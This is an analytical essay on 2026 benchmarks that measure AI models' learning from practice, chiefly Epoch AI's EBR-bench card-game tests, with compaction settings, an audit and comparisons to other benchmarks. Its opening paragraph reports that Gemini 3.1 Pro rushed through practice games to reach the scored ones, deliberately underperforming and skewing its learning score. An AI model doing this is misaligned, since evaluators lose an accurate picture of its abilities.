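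Gemini 3.1 Pro made even less use of its practice. In playthroughs 21 to 24 of a 30-game run, it ended each game as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted. A model can therefore get a learning score of zero because it did not practise seriously, so the score is weak evidence of how much it could have learned.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in the basic set-up. A later version of the guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. So these models could make some use of someone else's good advice, although they gained nothing measurable from their own notes.

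### Gains by October

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models had learning scores of 2 to 3.

A newer result comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That seems to overlook Opus 5.5, which gained almost a quarter of all the objectives. Opus 5.5 may have made its gain in a non-default setting, which would explain the omission. Since September, Epoch AI has also run versions in which a lead model can send up to four subagents to play games at the same time.

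The comparison with people comes from an experiment in July and August 2026, for which Epoch AI recruited 15 participants with varying experience of the game. Two dropped out early. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of up to 50% for high scores. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, frontier models scored higher on average than the median participant and occasionally matched the best. The highest human score is a perfect 21.

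Human learning scores are not directly comparable with the models' because people cannot forget eight games and start again. Epoch AI instead subtracts each participant's best score in the first two games from their best in the final two. The participants knew that the first games did not count, which could have made their early scores too low and their gains too large. Epoch AI thinks this effect was small because the transcripts showed people making a serious effort from the start. The gains could also be too small, because participants who already knew the game had less to learn.

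### The card that GPT-6 Astra exploited

GPT-6 Astra completed all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was.

Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September 2026 because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". It accepted that the strategy was legitimate, and the best human participant had used it too. When Epoch AI tested several other leading models without the card, their scores did not change significantly.

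The ban makes sense if the aim is to measure tactics and planning, but it also removes one of the most valuable things a player could learn. Discovering a powerful card through play, when others have overlooked it, is a good example of learning from experience. But a model that recognised the card's value as soon as it read the rules would get a very high game score and a learning score near zero. Astra's perfect games alone do not show whether it learned the card's value by playing or recognised it from the rules. Finding out would require comparing its ten-game and two-game runs with the card allowed.

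The ban also affects the comparison with people. Epoch AI's chart still shows the best participant's score as a reference line, although that person played with the card and current models play without it.

### Memory settings and an outside audit

In August, Epoch AI compared two compaction thresholds, 250,000 tokens and about 90% of each model's maximum context. With the lower threshold, a model keeps less of the original text and depends more on summaries and notes. The table converts the published differences from percentage points into objectives:

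| Model | Change in score with the lower threshold | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

For two of the five models, the threshold mattered about as much as eight practice games later did for most frontier models. The best threshold depended on the model, so testing them all at the same one could have changed their ranking. For a while Epoch AI used each model's better result, which is fairer but favours lucky runs. It now uses the lower threshold for every model except the Claude Fable series, which runs at about 90% of its maximum. The threshold probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 failed to improve in July, because the launch version used the one that suited it better.

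Epoch AI also paid Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench. Its July 2026 audit praised the design of the game tasks but was more critical of the benchmark as a measure of learning. It concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but weakens itself by not getting the best out of the models. Most of its suggestions concerned memory:

| Suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
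|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Compared ten playthroughs with two instead, because models compact several times in each game |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost much more and made little difference |
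| Warn models before compaction, and compact between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also a useful ability |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, although it found the case compelling, because users will mostly have each developer's own method |

The auditors had seen models fill their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and leave contradictions in them. Epoch AI's replies are consistent if the question is how well a model learns when someone uses it without special preparation. They leave open how well it could learn with a better memory system, and Epoch AI agrees that EBR-bench probably does not measure that upper limit.

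The shorter runs also don't fully address the first suggestion. They show that practice helped, but a model could have benefited from its notes, the automatic summaries or both. The audit also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August, after the flat results of July and before the gains of October.

### Was the change sharp?

The learning scores rose from about zero to between 2 and 5 in roughly three months. That is fast, but judging whether the rise was sharp relative to scale requires knowing how much larger the new models were, which the dates don't show. Estimates of training compute exist for only some of them. Epoch AI also plots scores against the Epoch Capabilities Index, but those are final scores, which include everything a model could do before it practised.

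The size of the change is uncertain too, because a learning score combines the noise in two sets of runs. Since September, Epoch AI has run most models five times per setting. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, five runs per setting would give a margin of error of nearly 3 objectives, so a single learning score of 2 or 3 could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when several models have such scores. Opus 5.5's gain of 5 would be well outside the margin.

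Steady progress at the game can also produce an accelerating score. By the formula for the length of a day, cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.1 cards per round adds 2.4 rounds to the day, while a cut of about the same size, from 2.1 to 0.6, adds 7.3. A model that reduces fatigue by equal steps therefore gains more time to pursue objectives with each step. Exact-match scoring has a similar effect, but here the acceleration comes from the rules of the game. Fatigue per round is worth tracking alongside the score because it can improve before a model completes any more objectives.

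Astra's success with the card looks more like a real jump, because a player either understands how to exploit it or does not. A similar pattern appears on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must work out by acting. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a "binary-like pattern" in how frontier models perform once they grasp a game's mechanics. But these jumps happen within a test, and they could occur in models of every size, with larger models making them more often.

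Epoch AI made no numerical forecast in July, so no prediction failed. It did ask whether models might go through a period when they could use notes from others but not write useful ones themselves. The strategy-guide results suggest that they were already in that period. The guide helped models before they could manage without it, like the hints that researchers use to forecast benchmark scores. Nobody had shown how to use this to predict when a model would first get a positive learning score.

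The results therefore support emergence in its weakest sense, in which earlier models lack an ability and later ones have it. Nobody has identified an internal mechanism for this kind of learning, so the complexity-science sense remains untested.

### Documents, task sequences and invented languages

Four other benchmarks from 2026 test different ways of learning:

| Benchmark | What the model learns from | What the tester measures |
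|---|---|---|
| CL-bench (February) | Documents in the prompt | Success on tasks that depend on the documents |
| Continual Learning Bench (June) | Earlier tasks in the same sequence | Gain over a version without memory |
| EdgeBench (July) | Feedback during hours of work | Score as time passes |
| ExplorationBench (September) | Trying out invented languages and logics | Improvement over repeated attempts |

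CL-bench gives a model unfamiliar material, such as the documentation for a new product or a large set of experimental results, and asks it to solve problems using that material. In February 2026 the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. A model reads everything once and answers without practice, so it could do very well on CL-bench and still repeat the same mistake in ten games of Earthborne Rangers. To measure how much a model learned from the material, a tester would subtract its score on the same questions without the material from its CL-bench score.

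*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, gives models a series of tasks from one of six areas, including database queries, software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in a series share hidden structure that a model can discover as it works, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy.

Suppose a company's database marks cancelled orders with the code 7, and no document explains this. A system with memory gets the first question about cancelled orders wrong, learns the code from the feedback, and answers the later ones correctly. A copy that starts each question with no memory of the earlier ones keeps making the same mistake. The gain is the difference between their scores.

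The benchmark also changes the environment partway through a series to test whether an improvement survives the change (Asawa, 2026, *Beyond Static Intelligence*). If the company started marking cancelled orders with a 9, a system that trusted its old notes could do worse than one with no memory. EBR-bench cannot test this because its rules stay the same throughout a run.

In July 2026, the leading entries on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard were:

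| System | Average reward | Average gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in-context learning | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| GPT-5.4, in-context learning | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |

The leaderboard ranks systems by reward, which includes what they could do without memory. By gain, the two versions of Sonnet 4.6 would tie for first among these three. Their gain is larger than their reward. If gain is the reward with memory minus the reward without it, then either the version without memory averaged less than zero or the two columns use different scales. Other models have since overtaken these, so the scores reflect mid-2026, not the current frontier.

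The top two systems kept their earlier experience in the prompt. According to a summary in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, this simple approach did better than dedicated memory products, possibly because the full record keeps details whose importance becomes clear only later, whereas a memory product must select early what to save. EBR-bench players must also choose what to save whenever their context fills up.

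### Does learning follow a scaling law?

EdgeBench, from ByteDance's Seed research team, has 134 tasks in six families, including scientific research, building software, proving theorems and playing games such as NetHack. The team estimates that a human expert would need an average of 57 hours per task. Models work on the tasks for hours and get feedback as they go.

When the researchers averaged scores over all the tasks and plotted them against time, they got a very regular curve. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* describes it as a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, with an average fit of $R^2 = 0.998$. On this measure, 1 is a perfect fit. A simple version of such a curve is

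$$s(t) = \frac{A}{1 + (t_0/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the highest score the model approaches, $t_0$ is the time it takes to reach half of $A$, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. If $t_0$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model reaches 20% of $A$ after 1 hour, 50% after 4 hours and 80% after 16.

An average score can rise smoothly even if models learn each task abruptly. Suppose every task is pass-or-fail, and a model solves 27 of the 134 within an hour, 67 within 4 hours and 107 within 16. Each task would go from 0 to 100% in a single step, but the average would still closely follow the curve above because one solved task raises it by only 0.75 points. A smooth loss curve can likewise be the sum of many abruptly learned skills.

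The close fit is also weak evidence for this particular formula. The cumulative normal curve, another common S-shape, stays within about one percentage point of a suitably scaled logistic curve. Scores that fit one with an $R^2$ of 0.998 would probably fit the other almost as well.

It is less clear how much of the rise comes from learning. A programmer who has worked for ten hours has written more code than one who has worked for two, even if neither learned anything. EdgeBench scores could rise with time for the same reason. To separate learning from accumulated work, testers could stop a model after ten hours, delete its work but keep its notes, and see whether it finishes the task faster the second time.

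ByteDance Seed also reports that learning speed doubles roughly every three months across generations of frontier models. If speed is measured by the time needed to reach a given score, a score that takes one model 12 hours would take a model released three months later about 6. The curve alone can't rule out that a newer model is faster because it already knows more, an advantage that a learning score is meant to remove.

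Other researchers can check the result on only part of the benchmark so far. The team released 51 of the 134 tasks in July 2026, including 14 of the 19 optimisation tasks but only 4 of the 39 in science and machine learning (ByteDance Seed, 2026). Science and machine learning tasks therefore make up 29% of the full benchmark but 8% of the public part, so the average over the public tasks could follow a noticeably different curve from the average over all 134.

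### Prior knowledge

The main attraction of ExplorationBench's design is that a model can't have memorised the rules of a newly invented language. Knowledge of real languages can still help, because a model trained on descriptions of hundreds of grammars will quickly check whether word order or word endings show who did what to whom.

Learning scores have the same limitation. Subtracting the score without practice removes the effect of knowledge that helps equally in both conditions, but not of knowledge that becomes useful only with practice. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about card games may have learned to try several decks before choosing one, which helps much more over ten games than over two. Practice may also help partly through task recognition, by prompting the model to use strategies it had already learned.

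Leaked answers are less of a problem here than on an ordinary benchmark. If a developer trained a model on good strategies for Earthborne Rangers, the model would probably play well from its first game. Its final score would rise, but its learning score would tend to fall because it would have less to learn. Memorised strategies therefore do not easily explain the October gains. Training on many similar games is a likelier explanation, since it could teach a model how to practise. In July, Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly improve performance.

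### Notes, harnesses and hidden jumps

EBR-bench tests a model together with its notes and its compaction method. If the system fails to improve, the model may have learned nothing from its games, learned the right lesson but failed to write it down, or written a good note and then ignored it. Testers could distinguish these causes by swapping notes between models. If a model improves with another model's notes but not with its own, it probably has trouble writing useful notes. If it cannot improve with anyone's notes, it has trouble using them. The strategy guide, written by a person, was a test of this kind.

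A harness, the program that connects a model to a task, can matter even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, with no change to the model's weights. The harness also reran low-scoring games with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but this could hardly account for a rise of 82 points.

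Memory alone can also raise scores substantially. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the default harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning.

Given these results, a low learning score may not reflect a limit on the model. However, Epoch AI tried Claude Code, Codex and code execution in a few informal experiments before the July launch and saw no significant improvement, so under-elicitation may not explain every failure. Zeng and colleagues' harness prompts the model to form, test and revise a hypothesis, which is a large part of knowing how to learn. The high score therefore shows what the model can do when given that method, but not that it would have chosen the method itself.

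Averages over runs can hide how a model learned, just as averages over tasks can. Suppose a model discovers the same trick in each of five runs, and each time its score jumps from 5 to 15 objectives. If the discoveries come after the second, third, fifth, sixth and eighth playthroughs, the average rises from 5 to 15 in steps of 2, and the model seems to improve gradually. Average scores from the final playthroughs can mislead too. Astra had a perfect score on just over half its attempts with the card, so its average described neither the successful attempts nor the rest. To tell sudden discoveries from gradual improvement, readers would need the score of every playthrough in every run. Epoch AI stopped publishing its charts of learning across playthroughs in September 2026, shortly before it reported the first clear gains.
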